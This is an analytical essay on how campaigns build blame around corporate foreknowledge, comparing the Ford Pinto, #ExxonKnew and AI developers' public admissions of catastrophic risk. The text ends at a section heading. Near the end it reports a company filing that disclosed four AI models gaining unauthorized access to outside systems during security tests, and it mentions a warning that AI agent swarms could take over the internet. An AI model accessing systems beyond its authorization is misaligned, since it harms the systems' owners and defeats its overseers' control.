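# Blaming an industry for what it knew, when AI developers openly admit catastrophic risk

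## How campaigns turn a danger into a wrong with a culprit

Campaigns against dangerous industries often rest on a foreknowledge narrative, an account in which a company knew its product was seriously dangerous and carried on. The best-known recent example concerns the oil company Exxon, which campaigners accuse of knowing that its products would heat the planet while telling the public otherwise. Artificial intelligence is an odd target for the same accusation because leaders of the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), say in public that their technology could end humanity, and they go on building it. Whether this openness weakens or strengthens the accusation depends on the accusation's components, which sociologists who study protest have terms to describe.

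### Frames and injustice

The basic term is "frame", which the sociologist Erving Goffman used in 1974 for the patterns of interpretation with which people perceive and label what happens around them. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of research on protest, describes how later scholars developed the idea. Activists use a collective action frame to simplify part of the world in order to win recruits, gain the sympathy of bystanders and discourage opponents. A frame is narrower than an ideology and easier to change. Activists work it out by arguing with one another, the press and the state, so it is more than the sum of individual members' views.

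William Gamson, another sociologist, argued in 1992 that such frames have three components: injustice, agency and identity. Injustice is moral indignation, which involves emotion as well as a judgment about what is fair. Agency is the belief that people can change the situation by acting together. Identity is the sense of who "we" are, usually in opposition to a "they" with other interests or values. Gamson considered a "they" useful because, without an adversary, the target of a campaign tends to stay an abstraction, like hunger or war, and nobody can tell whose policy has to change.

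His condition for the injustice component matters most here. It requires "motivated human actors" who bear some of the responsibility for the harm. An actor who wants profit, fears a rival, or sincerely hopes to do good has motives, so the condition does not require malice. An injustice frame presents a harm as a wrong for which identifiable people are partly responsible, and it can do this without alleging that anyone lied. A culprit frame is an injustice frame that also names the company, industry or person as the wrongdoer.

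Gamson also claimed that every collective action frame is an injustice frame. Benford and Snow find little support for this, and they doubt that religious, self-help or identity movements always need one. But they do find injustice frames in almost all movements that want political or economic change, and a campaign to restrain an industry is such a movement.

An early and very compact culprit frame concerned the Ford Pinto, a 1970s American car with a fuel tank prone to catch fire. In *Pinto Madness*, an article for *Mother Jones* magazine, Dowie (1977) wrote that for seven years Ford sold cars in which "it knew hundreds of people would needlessly burn to death". The sentence identifies a company, a period and a large number of victims, and "needlessly" implies that Ford had a safer option. But the accusation depends mostly on "it knew". Without those words, the sentence would describe a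 terrible defect that a reader might blame on bad engineering.

The words "Ford knew" are also the most open to dispute. *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017) recounts a 1999 argument by the sociologists Lee and Ermann that decision-makers inside a corporation do not consciously choose to market an unsafe vehicle. They attributed the amoral calculation to the institutional culture of Ford and the wider car industry. If they are right, a culprit frame can name the right company and still misdescribe how the harm came about, since "Ford knew" suggests a single mind that knew of the danger and decided to sell the car anyway.

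### Where blame sits

Benford and Snow divide framing into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and who or what caused it, prognostic framing proposes a remedy, and motivational framing gives people a reason to take part. Assigning blame is part of diagnostic framing, and a movement can hardly choose a target for its pressure without it.

Campaigners who agree on a problem may still disagree about who or what is to blame. The closest precedent for AI is the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, studied by Benford, which also feared a catastrophe that had not happened. Its members all wanted to prevent nuclear war but quarrelled bitterly over its main cause, variously blaming the defence industry, capitalism, runaway technology, moral decline, an outdated system of states, and the United States, the Soviet Union or both. Some research suggests that a group's diagnosis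 narrows the range of remedies it will regard as reasonable. For example, a campaigner who blames one AI company will want that company to stop, but someone who blames the competition between companies will think that stopping one of them achieves little.

People can also blame one institution and be angry at another. Benford and Snow cite a comparison of farmers' protests in the Netherlands and Spain, in which many farmers were unsure whom to hold responsible for their situation. Dutch respondents held the European Union responsible, yet they were angry with their own government or with politics as a whole.

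The benefit of a clear culprit is less certain than campaign manuals suggest. In *Narrative and Social Movements*, Polletta and Chen report the standard advice that a frame should have a clear "we" who suffer the injustice and an obvious "they" who are responsible for it. They point out that scholars have asserted this more often than they have tested it, and that nobody had established whether effective frames depend on a clearly defined adversary.

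A related experiment in *Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power* divided about 1,580 people into four groups and gave three of them different narratives about the cost and complexity of American health care. People given a narrative about unaffordability blamed patients less than the control group did (an average rating of 2.05, against 2.33). But the dominant narrative reduced people's intention to take part in social justice activities, and a narrative about complexity, written to counter it, also left intentions slightly below the control group's, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. A campaign may therefore change whom the public blames without making more people willing to act.

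### From accident to intent

A diagnosis has to identify the kind of cause as well as who is behind it. The political scientist Deborah Stone sorted such accounts into four kinds in a 1989 essay, later reprinted in an anthology as *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (2022). *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter of a public administration textbook, explains them. Accidental causes are matters of fate or luck. Inadvertent causes are well-meant actions with unintended results. Intentional causes are actions by people who knowingly did harm. Mechanical causes operate through an intermediary with no will of its own, or through people who automatically carry out someone else's will.

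Stone's scheme leaves a wide gap between harm that nobody foresaw and harm that somebody knowingly caused, and most accusations against industries fall into it. Lawyers fill it by grading the actor's state of mind on a scale of four degrees.

- **Accident:** nobody is at fault. A hurricane floods a town.
- **Negligence:** the actor runs an unreasonable risk without noticing it. Officials cut a vaccination budget and do not realise that measles will spread.
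- **Recklessness:** the actor is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk to others and goes ahead. A grand jury made this charge against Ford after three women died in a Pinto; the indictment, which a Cato Institute article quotes, accused the company of having "recklessly" approved a design likely to burst into flames when struck from behind. (An indictment is an accusation and not a finding.)
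- **Intent:** the actor wants the harm, or is practically certain that it will follow. *Developing Causal Stories* puts here the cigarette manufacturers who went on selling after they had received evidence that cigarettes were harmful.

The tobacco example is close to the border between recklessness and intent. No cigarette company wanted its customers to die, but sales were so large that some deaths were almost certain, which moves the case towards intent. Where a catastrophe is only possible, the same decision to carry on is at most reckless, and that is the degree of fault an accuser of the AI companies can plausibly allege. Recklessness requires both that the actor was aware of the risk and that the risk was unjustified. Someone who admits being aware of the risk can still argue that the benefits, or the alternatives, made it worth running.

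Accounts of a danger can shift from blaming nature to blaming people while the danger itself stays the same. *Measles, Media and Memory* (Conis and Hoenicke, 2021) analysed 309 articles about measles published over five decades in two Californian newspapers. When the vaccine arrived in 1963, reporters still treated the disease as an act of nature. From the late 1960s they attributed its persistence to an innocently ignorant public and an irresponsible government, and after 2000 to individuals who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. As responsibility shifted towards people, the disease was also described as more serious. Early reports mentioned its reputation for being benign, while later ones called it deadly and never mild. The study covers what journalists wrote, not what their readers came to believe, but it suggests that a campaign can recast a misfortune as misconduct without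 any new harm. This is easier when a solution exists, because each measles case after the vaccine arrived was one that somebody had failed to prevent.

The public came to see corporate harm as deviant in a similar way. According to the study *Corporate Homicide*, people had once discussed unsafe products and pollution as matters for regulators and civil courts, but increasingly spoke of them as crimes.

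Industries try to direct blame away from themselves. *A Framing Analysis of Consultation Submissions on the WHO Global Strategy* examined what governments, companies and charities told the World Health Organization about harmful drinking. Some submissions traced the harm to a minority who fail to drink "responsibly", a word that none of them defined. Private-sector bodies made this argument most often, and it moves the blame from the seller to the customer. Blame can also be moved to what Stone calls a mechanical cause. After Hawaii sent out a false missile alert in 2018, officials attributed the slow correction to a flaw in the alert system, although a human error had set the alert off. Stone's description of mechanical causes includes things "designed, programmed, or trained by humans", which fits an AI model well. A developer who blames the model's behaviour is making this kind of argument,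 and an accuser will answer that people trained the model.

### A harm that has not happened

Nearly all these cases have casualties. Dowie could write about people who burned, and Ford's prosecutor could name three victims in his indictment. Benford and Snow cite many studies of movements that identify the victims of an injustice and emphasize what was done to them. Campaigners can't do this with extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. It threatens everyone, but no one can yet come forward and describe the injury, and no one would be left to complain if the worst happened.

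This is a problem of frame resonance, the term for how far a frame convinces and moves the people it is aimed at. Benford and Snow trace resonance to credibility and salience. A frame is credible when its claims hang together and match what its advocates do, when the advocates themselves seem trustworthy or expert, and when people can see something in the world that looks like evidence. It is salient when it touches beliefs that are central to people's lives, fits their everyday experience and agrees with stories their culture already tells. Much of this remains hypothesis, as the two authors make clear. Still, a danger that lies in the future does badly on precisely the points of visible evidence and everyday experience. (It may do better on familiar stories, given how many people know a tale about a creation that destroys its maker.)

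Making a danger sound larger can discourage the people campaigning against it. In the disarmament movement, activists who stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was ended up with less faith that they could do anything about it. They responded by appealing to duty, saying that people ought to act whether or not they expected to win.

People also seem to assign responsibility differently before and after a disaster. *The Food Warden*, a study of responsibility for products of synthetic biology, gave participants a scenario in which children fell ill, probably from a retailer's bad meat. Participants gave the retailer only limited responsibility beforehand but much more after they heard about the illness, when most blamed the retailer rather than the technology's developers. The limited responsibility beforehand is discouraging for campaigns that want to name a culprit for a future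 event. But *The Food Warden* offers the conjecture that people looking ahead may attend to causes early in the chain, because prevention is easiest there, whereas after a disaster they focus on whatever came immediately before it. If so, a technology's makers are more exposed to blame before a catastrophe than the low overall level of blame would suggest.

The law has terms for wronging people by endangering them. The indictment of Ford charged the company with causing three deaths and also with recklessly creating "a substantial risk of bodily harm". But the prosecutor brought even that second charge only after the deaths.

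When there is no injured party, a campaign's framing has to rely more on the conduct of the accused. Testimony from injured people suggests that conduct can matter a good deal. *Humanising Government Inquiry* reports that New Zealand patients harmed by surgical mesh rarely accepted that "the system" was to blame and wanted someone to take responsibility. They also distinguished the injury from how institutions treated them afterwards. One patient said that physical injuries happen and can be tolerated, but that two specialists' refusal to consider that she had any injury at all was "far, far worse".

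Her complaint concerned a denial that came after the harm. Concealment, which means hiding, denying or playing down a known danger, can create a grievance before any harm arrives, because the people a company has deceived have already lost the chance to decide for themselves with the facts in hand. They can be angry about that today, whatever happens to the climate or to anything else. People also treat concealment as evidence that the danger is serious, since they readily assume that a company would not bother to hide a trivial risk.

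When a company or its leaders publicly admit that their own product could cause catastrophe, an accuser can no longer say that the public was deceived about that danger. Gamson's condition still holds, because human actors with motives still bear part of the responsibility. But the accuser now has to base the case on the decision to go ahead, and persuade people that the risk is unjustified without a lie to show them.

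## What Exxon knew, what it said, and how campaigners used the difference

Campaigners against Exxon could show that the company's public statements about climate change contradicted its own research. That research grew out of a July 1977 meeting where James Black, a senior company scientist, told Exxon's Management Committee that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way humans were altering the climate. Inside Climate News used company papers and interviews with former employees to reconstruct what happened next in *Exxon's Own Research Confirmed Fossil Fuels' Role in Global Warming Decades Ago* (2015). In 1978 Black told a wider group of managers and scientists that outside researchers estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2 to 3 °C. He thought humanity had five to ten years before hard decisions about energy might become critical.

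Exxon responded by paying for research. In 1979 it equipped a supertanker to measure how fast the oceans absorb carbon dioxide, budgeting more than $1 million over three years, and in 1980 it assembled a team of climate modellers. In 1982 its environmental affairs office prepared a primer on global warming, which circulated widely among managers, marked "not to be distributed externally". According to the primer, preventing global warming "would require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion", and without them "potentially catastrophic events" had to be considered. That September Roger Cohen, who headed theoretical sciences at Exxon's corporate laboratories, reported "a clear scientific consensus" that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3 °C of warming, give or take 1.5 °C.

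Although the primer was confidential, the science in it was not. Cohen warned that the press might connect his team's conclusions to Exxon's main business, but he recommended publishing them anyway as an "ethical responsibility". Exxon agreed, and its researchers published at least three peer-reviewed papers in 1983 and 1984. Anyone who read the relevant journals could have learned much of what Exxon's managers knew about the greenhouse effect. If the company concealed anything, it did so in its later statements to the general public.

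### How good the projections were

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tried to measure how much the company's scientists had understood. They reviewed 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications from 1982 to 2014. They scored only documents that projected temperatures over time and gave the future carbon dioxide levels (or other influences on the climate) behind the projection. Seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003 qualified. Some contained high, middle and low scenarios, so the twelve documents yielded 16 projections. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of these, usually with academics, and had taken the other four from outside research.

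The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that thermometers recorded between its publication and 2019, or its final year if that came sooner. The simplest comparison uses warming per decade. But a forecaster can get the physics right and still predict the wrong temperature, because people burn more or less fuel than expected. So the researchers also compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of "forcing", which is the change in the planet's energy balance that greenhouse gases cause. They converted this to the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would imply:

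implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The radiative forcing from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide is 3.7 watts per square metre. A projection counted as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero.

On warming per decade, 10 of the 16 projections passed, or 63%. After the adjustment for forcing, 12 passed, or 75%. The researchers then counted each graph or table once, instead of treating its scenarios separately, and got 10 out of 12 (83%) and 9 out of 12 (75%). This is the source of the widely quoted range of 63 to 83%. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04 °C of warming per decade, against 0.19 ± 0.03 °C for 18 academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007. (Two of those 18 were also among Exxon's 16, but leaving them out made almost no difference.)

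A projection with wide error bars can pass this kind of test fairly easily, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score. A score of 100% is a perfect match, and a score below zero is worse than predicting no warming. Exxon's projections averaged 67% and the independent ones 69%. Exxon's best projection, from a 1985 paper, scored 99% on warming per decade. The three scenarios that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on the same measure.

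These scores are weaker evidence of what Exxon knew than they look, because nobody in 1982 could check a forecast for 2019, and a forecast can come true by luck. The earliest projection in the set, from Black's 1977 material, overestimated the warming and scored below zero after the adjustment for forcing. The close agreement between Exxon's scientists and their contemporaries is better evidence. The uncertainty in their projections (±21%) was close to that of independent academics (±16%), and the range excluded zero human-caused warming. No company scientist suggested in these documents that human-caused warming would not occur.

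There is good evidence that Exxon knew about as much as academic and government scientists did. That makes its foreknowledge hard to dispute. It also means Exxon was not keeping a scientific secret, since governments had the same knowledge and could have acted on it.

### What the company told the public

Hansen's testimony made global warming front-page news. In an internal memo that same year, an Exxon employee described a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Supran and colleagues compared the company's later public statements with its scientists' work.

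| Subject | Company scientists | Company in public |
|---|---|---|
| Climate models | 1985: the scientist leading Exxon's modelling calls it "state of the art" | 1999: chief executive Lee Raymond says projections rest on "completely unproven climate models" or speculation |
| A coming ice age | 1977: Black shows managers a graph of a "super-interglacial", hotter than any time in at least 150,000 years | 2001: a press release recalls that people worried about global cooling in the 1970s |
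| When human influence would become detectable | 1979 to 1985: eleven documents give estimates with a median of 2000, give or take five years | 2004: the company says that uncertainties still limit any judgment about the human role |
| The effect of higher concentrations | 1982: a projection implies 1.3 °C more warming at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 450 | 2015: chief executive Rex Tillerson says "We do not really know" the difference |
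| How much carbon the world can still emit | 1982 to 2005: five studies yield limits consistent with today's estimates | The researchers know of no warning to investors, customers or the public |

Most of these pairs are many years apart, which weakens the accusation, because the company may have changed its mind in between, and a chief executive in 1999 may never have read a memo from 1985. Some pairs are closer. Exxon scientists co-wrote a peer-reviewed warming projection in 1997, the same year Raymond questioned whether the Earth was really warming. They published two more in 2003, a year before the company's statement about the human role.

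*What Exxon knew about the Earth's melting Arctic* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2015) reports another contrast between Exxon's statements and its research, both from the same period. In 1990 a dissident shareholder asked Exxon's board for a plan to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and the board replied that the facts and the projected effects were "very unclear". At the time, Ken Croasdale, an ice researcher at Exxon's Canadian subsidiary, Imperial Oil, was leading a team that studied how warming would affect the company's Arctic operations. The team worked from 1986 to 1992 and used climate models from NASA and the Canadian Climate Centre, models that Exxon's executives later publicly dismissed as unreliable. In 1991 Croasdale told a conference of engineers that greenhouse gases were rising because of fossil fuels, adding that "Nobody disputes this fact".

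Croasdale's work is more ambiguous than the contrast suggests, though. He did not recommend basing investments on the warming scenarios, because he thought the science was still uncertain. A careful company will plan for a danger it considers possible but unproven, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. The Arctic studies show that Exxon took warming seriously, but they are weaker evidence that it was sure of it.

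Exxon could honestly say in 1990 that it was unclear how fast the planet would warm, and its own scientists shared that doubt, but doubt about whether humans were warming the planet at all became much harder to defend. *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (Supran, 2024), written testimony to the US Senate, cites a *New York Times* advertisement from 2000 called "Unsettled Science", in which the company claimed that scientists could not attribute the recent rise in temperature to human causes. Five years earlier, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, had found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. The company's chief climate scientist had contributed to that report.

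Supran and Oreskes counted at least 45 advertisements and other public statements between 1996 and 2017 that contradicted mainstream science. That total includes statements by Mobil, which was a separate company until it merged with Exxon in 1999, so Exxon was not responsible for all of the early ones.

### From the tobacco archives to a slogan

Campaigners had hoped for documents like these before journalists published them. In June 2012 about two dozen scientists, lawyers and public opinion specialists met in La Jolla, California, to discuss what the campaign against tobacco could teach people working on climate change. Oreskes helped organise the meeting. *Establishing Accountability for Climate Change Damages* (Shulman, 2012) reports the discussion and was written for the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Climate Accountability Institute, which held the event.

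For decades, cigarette companies won in court by arguing that smokers accepted the risk and that nobody could attribute a specific death to smoking. The science had hardly changed when they began to lose, but juries could now see that the companies had known of the harm while publicly denying it. Roberta Walburn, a lawyer in the lawsuit Minnesota brought in 1994, told the workshop that internal documents spared her team a battle between rival experts, because they could tell the court, "just look at the companies' own words". The case uncovered some 35 million pages. Newspapers had long since reported that smoking causes cancer, so their headlines in the 1990s were about the lies, the marketing to children and the manipulation of nicotine.

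The organisers thought that similar documents "may well exist in the vaults of the fossil fuel industry". Participants listed ways to get them, including lawsuits, congressional hearings and subpoenas from "a single sympathetic state attorney general". They also discussed work by Richard Heede, another organiser, to calculate how much of the carbon in the atmosphere had come from each large producer's fuel since 1864. Some participants worried that ordinary Americans would think it unfair to blame a company for years in which it hadn't known that carbon dioxide was harmful. To blame a company for its share of the emissions, the campaigners also needed to show what it knew and when.

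The participants disagreed about how angry the campaign should be. One called outrage "hugely important to generate". Daniel Yankelovich, a public opinion researcher, answered that a more adversarial debate would close more minds. He accepted, though, that a legal case about disinformation could sway the public, as had happened with tobacco. The climate scientist Myles Allen feared that too hostile a tone would hand a victory to the people spreading doubt.

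Bergkamp (2015), in *Accountability for Climate Change Damages*, reads Shulman's summary as evidence of a plan to manipulate public opinion. He has a point about the order of events, because the participants were discussing a narrative "that creates public outrage" before they had the documents to support one. But people who go looking for evidence may still find something genuine. Nor did the journalists of 2015 depend on the subpoenas that the workshop had imagined. The *Los Angeles Times* and its partners at Columbia University's journalism school found their documents in a Calgary museum and in the company's own historical collection at the University of Texas. (The funders of the Columbia project included two Rockefeller charities and the Open Society Foundations, which the newspaper disclosed, adding that they had no influence over the articles.)

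Inside Climate News, a non-profit newsroom, published the first of its nine articles on 16 September 2015 after an eight-month investigation, and the *Los Angeles Times* followed on 9 October. Daily Kos used the hashtag #ExxonKnew in *Exxon Confirmed Climate Change in 1982 Before Attacking It in 1989* on the day the first article appeared. A month later, police arrested the writer and campaigner Bill McKibben during a protest at an Exxon station in Vermont. New York's attorney general opened an investigation of the company, and the Goldsmith Awards, a journalism prize, credited the reporting with prompting it. Banerjee, Song and colleagues say on the main page of the full series, *Exxon The Road Not Taken*, that it gave rise to both the hashtag and many climate lawsuits. The editors at Inside Climate News later described the series as "now more commonly known as #ExxonKnew".

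"Exxon knew" has the same form as Dowie's accusation against Ford and is easy to adapt to other companies, as campaigners did with #ShellKnew and #TotalKnew. The slogan leaves out what Exxon said in public, although much of the journalists' work was about that.

### The parts of the accusation

The accusation has five elements: knowledge, denial, continued sale, obstruction of policy, and profit. Some are much better documented than others.

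The 1982 primer and Cohen's report of the same year are the best evidence that Exxon knew of the danger. The primer matters more for blame because it connected the danger to the company's product and went to managers, who could have acted on it. A scientist's memo that stayed in a laboratory would prove less about the company.

Showing denial requires a public statement and some evidence that the speaker knew better. Raymond's speeches and the 2000 advertisement are the public statements. The 1988 memo on emphasizing uncertainty is the closest thing to evidence of intent, because it shows a decision about what impression to give. It doesn't amount to an instruction to lie, because the science was uncertain in some respects.

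Exxon's oil sales were public, so the relevant documents are those that show the company weighing the danger while it planned new production. Inside Climate News reported that Exxon worried throughout the 1980s about the carbon dioxide that a huge gas field off Indonesia would release. Exxon also had reports that synthetic oil from coal, tar sands and shale, which it was counting on to meet future demand, could add significantly to emissions. It mentioned none of this in its annual filings with securities regulators. The accusation that Exxon kept selling oil is weak by itself, as the veteran tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz conceded at La Jolla. He said that people need some form of energy, whereas cigarettes have no useful purpose.

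The main evidence of obstruction concerns the Global Climate Coalition, an alliance of large companies that Exxon helped to found and lead. According to Supran, it spent $13 million campaigning against the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. In a plan leaked in 1998, Exxon, Chevron, their trade association and several allied groups defined victory as the moment when average citizens and the media "recognize uncertainties in climate science". As evidence that the lobbying worked, Supran quotes the State Department telling the coalition that President Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part based on input from you". Officials tend to flatter the people they meet, so this may overstate the coalition's influence, but campaigners rarely have any such statement.

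Of these elements, profit has the most striking document but the weakest link to the rest. Croasdale said in 1992 that warming "can only help lower exploration and development costs" in the Beaufort Sea, north of Canada and Alaska. His team expected the ice-free drilling season there to grow from two months to between three and five, and he thought this might cut the costs of exploratory drilling and construction by 30 to 50%. But he also warned of higher seas, bigger waves and thawing ground under the company's pipelines, and nothing in his work suggests that Exxon denied climate change so that the Arctic would melt. A 1980 Exxon communications plan, which Supran also quotes, comes closer to showing a motive. It called the climate research significant to the company because future public decisions "could impose limits on fossil fuel combustion".

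Denial makes each of the other elements look worse. Many people regard corporate lobbying against treaties as ordinary politics until they learn that the lobbyists were misinforming them. Continued sale also looks worse, because a company that misled its customers can hardly argue that they accepted the danger. But a company can know about a danger, keep selling, profit and obstruct laws without lying. An accuser who had to give up denial could still make the other accusations, but would lose much of what makes people angry about them.

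### Exxon's reply

When Inside Climate News put its findings to Exxon in 2015, company spokesman Richard Keil replied that the conclusions of Exxon's scientists had always been "solidly within the mainstream" of scientific opinion. He added that the risk of climate change was real and warranted action. Chief executive Darren Woods told a congressional hearing in 2021 that the company's public statements had also been consistent with the scientific consensus. Exxon has also argued that its critics recast internal debate as a disinformation campaign.

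The point about debate has some merit. Exxon was a huge organisation whose employees did argue over findings and policy, and several of the scientists who had confirmed the consensus in the early 1980s, including Cohen, later sided with Raymond in public. The slogan leaves out such disagreements, just as "Ford knew" did. But internal debate is no defence against the charge of denial, which concerns what Exxon told people outside the company, including through advertising in a national newspaper.

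Exxon has attacked the researchers as well. It objected that Oreskes had done paid work for plaintiffs' lawyers. According to Supran, it also ran a social media campaign between 2017 and 2020 accusing him and Oreskes of producing "manufactured" science for political ends. The 2023 paper discloses that both gave expert input to some of the lawsuits and supported campaigns for institutions to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Oreskes also helped organise the La Jolla workshop. Supran answers that Exxon never disputed how he and Oreskes had classified any of its statements, even in its formal critique of their earlier research.

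The researchers' involvement is a good reason to check their work. The projections are easier to check than the public quotations, because they come from documents in public archives, one of which Exxon maintains, and anyone with the graphs and a temperature record can repeat the scoring. The quotations are more open to bias because the researchers picked them as illustrations. In their earlier study of the company's communications, they found that a majority promoted doubt, but others may not have.

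Exxon's best defence on what it knew is Keil's statement that its scientists were in the mainstream at all times, but that statement undermines its defence against the charge of denial. In 2005 Raymond told a television interviewer that natural variability had to do with sunspots and "the wobble of the Earth", and that the science could not determine whether humans were causing the warming. If Keil was right, Raymond was not passing on what the company's scientists had concluded.

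## What AI executives have admitted, and whether they mean it

AI executives have discussed the danger of their product in blog posts and interviews, whereas campaigners needed archives to find out what Exxon's managers had read about theirs. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said in public that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes both remarks in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late 2024 Obsolete article on what technology executives say about AI risk.

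Admissions like these don't all commit the speaker to the same degree. An executive can pass off a remark made on stage as a joke, or change his mind. A statement he signed with his rivals is harder to disown, and one his company filed with a regulator is harder still.

### Remarks and probabilities

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, records what the leaders of each company have said. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. He told US senators in 2023 that the chance of it killing everyone was "above zero", and in 2024 he put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10 to 20%. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, compared the danger to climate change in 2023. He said that governments had taken too long to respond to global warming and could not risk the same delay with AI.

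Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the best-known estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as giving a 10 to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". On another occasion he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) cites that remark alongside Musk's estimate.

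Journalists often turn these figures into estimates of extinction risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Amodei's 10 to 25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But a civilization can go catastrophically wrong and leave billions of people alive, so his estimate for extinction alone could be much lower. "Goes bad" is even vaguer. An accuser can accurately say that these men think there is a substantial chance of disaster, but not that they think there is a one in four chance that everyone dies.

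Executives' past remarks may also no longer reflect their views. In November 2023 Altman told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* described life during the arrival of superintelligence as "impressive but manageable".

### Statements that others signed or endorsed

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it, as did several of their co-founders and two co-founders of xAI. This is the plainest joint admission the industry has made, since it uses the word "extinction" and has no conditions. But the signatories gave no probability, promised no action, and did not mention that some of them were building AI themselves.

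OpenAI went a little further in a November 2025 document, writing that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and that nobody should deploy such systems "without being able to robustly align and control them". Critics can hold OpenAI to that condition.

In 2026 the companies began to talk about slowing down. Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from slower development if the company's global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public days earlier. In late July more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which called for a mechanism to slow AI development. When Ghaffary asked the companies about the growing alarm among their staff, an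 Anthropic spokesperson favoured "a lawful, verifiable way to work together" on the pace of releases. OpenAI referred her to an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had written about "coordinating to slow down future development as needed".

Amodei made the argument himself on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents (programs that act on their own) capable of taking over the internet. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that his counterparts at OpenAI, xAI and DeepMind backed the call for a slowdown. Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but it made any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. Ten days after the essay, it released a new version of Opus, one of its most capable models.

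### The share prospectus

On 26 October 2026 the admission appeared in a document that carries legal liability. Before a US company can sell shares to the public, it must file a prospectus, on a form called the S-1, and list the "risk factors" that could cost investors money. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question of how the lawyers would word the risk of ending civilization.

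Anthropic worded its admission carefully. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the main sentence in full. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", then adds regulators, policymakers and people in the industry. The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not build and run them with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic describes the risk as greatest if people misuse or weaponize the systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

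In that sentence, Anthropic reports other people's concern without fully endorsing it. It does not say that those people are right, or that its own models are the ones to fear. Some of the coverage left out these qualifications. When a draft leaked in September, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that the company had disclosed that its technology "poses" existential risks.

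In another sentence of the filing, Anthropic states more directly that advanced systems "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" unless they are developed and deployed responsibly. The company adds that it tries to reduce such risks but "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical commentary, quotes both passages and treats the filing as a fair, if extravagant, example of its genre.

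Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, went through the filing in his newsletter, thezvi, and thinks it plays the danger down "quite a lot". In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice", and treats alignment, the problem of making a model pursue what its developers intend, as a mostly ordinary difficulty. He believes the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company".

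His complaint fits the main sentence well, but it fits the passages about Anthropic's own models less well, because those are fairly blunt. The company wrote that its most capable models have shown abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic also warned that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures, and it doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

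Much of the press coverage dwelt on the length of Anthropic's risk section, which is a poor measure of danger. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the section takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. A chart in Mills's article gives word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta, but Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not suspected of endangering humanity, ranks second with 50,400. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's list is unusual because it includes human extinction. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* points out that few companies, if any, have told investors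 that their technology could lead to that.

The prospectus is a weaker admission in substance than Amodei's interviews. Its sentences on existential risk give no probability, and the longer one attributes the fear to unnamed people. But it carries weight because the company made the statement formally, to people deciding whether to invest. The State of AI, a small news site, observes that Anthropic had long been able to discuss existential risk with little consequence, whereas managers are legally responsible for what they tell investors.

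### An industry that disagrees

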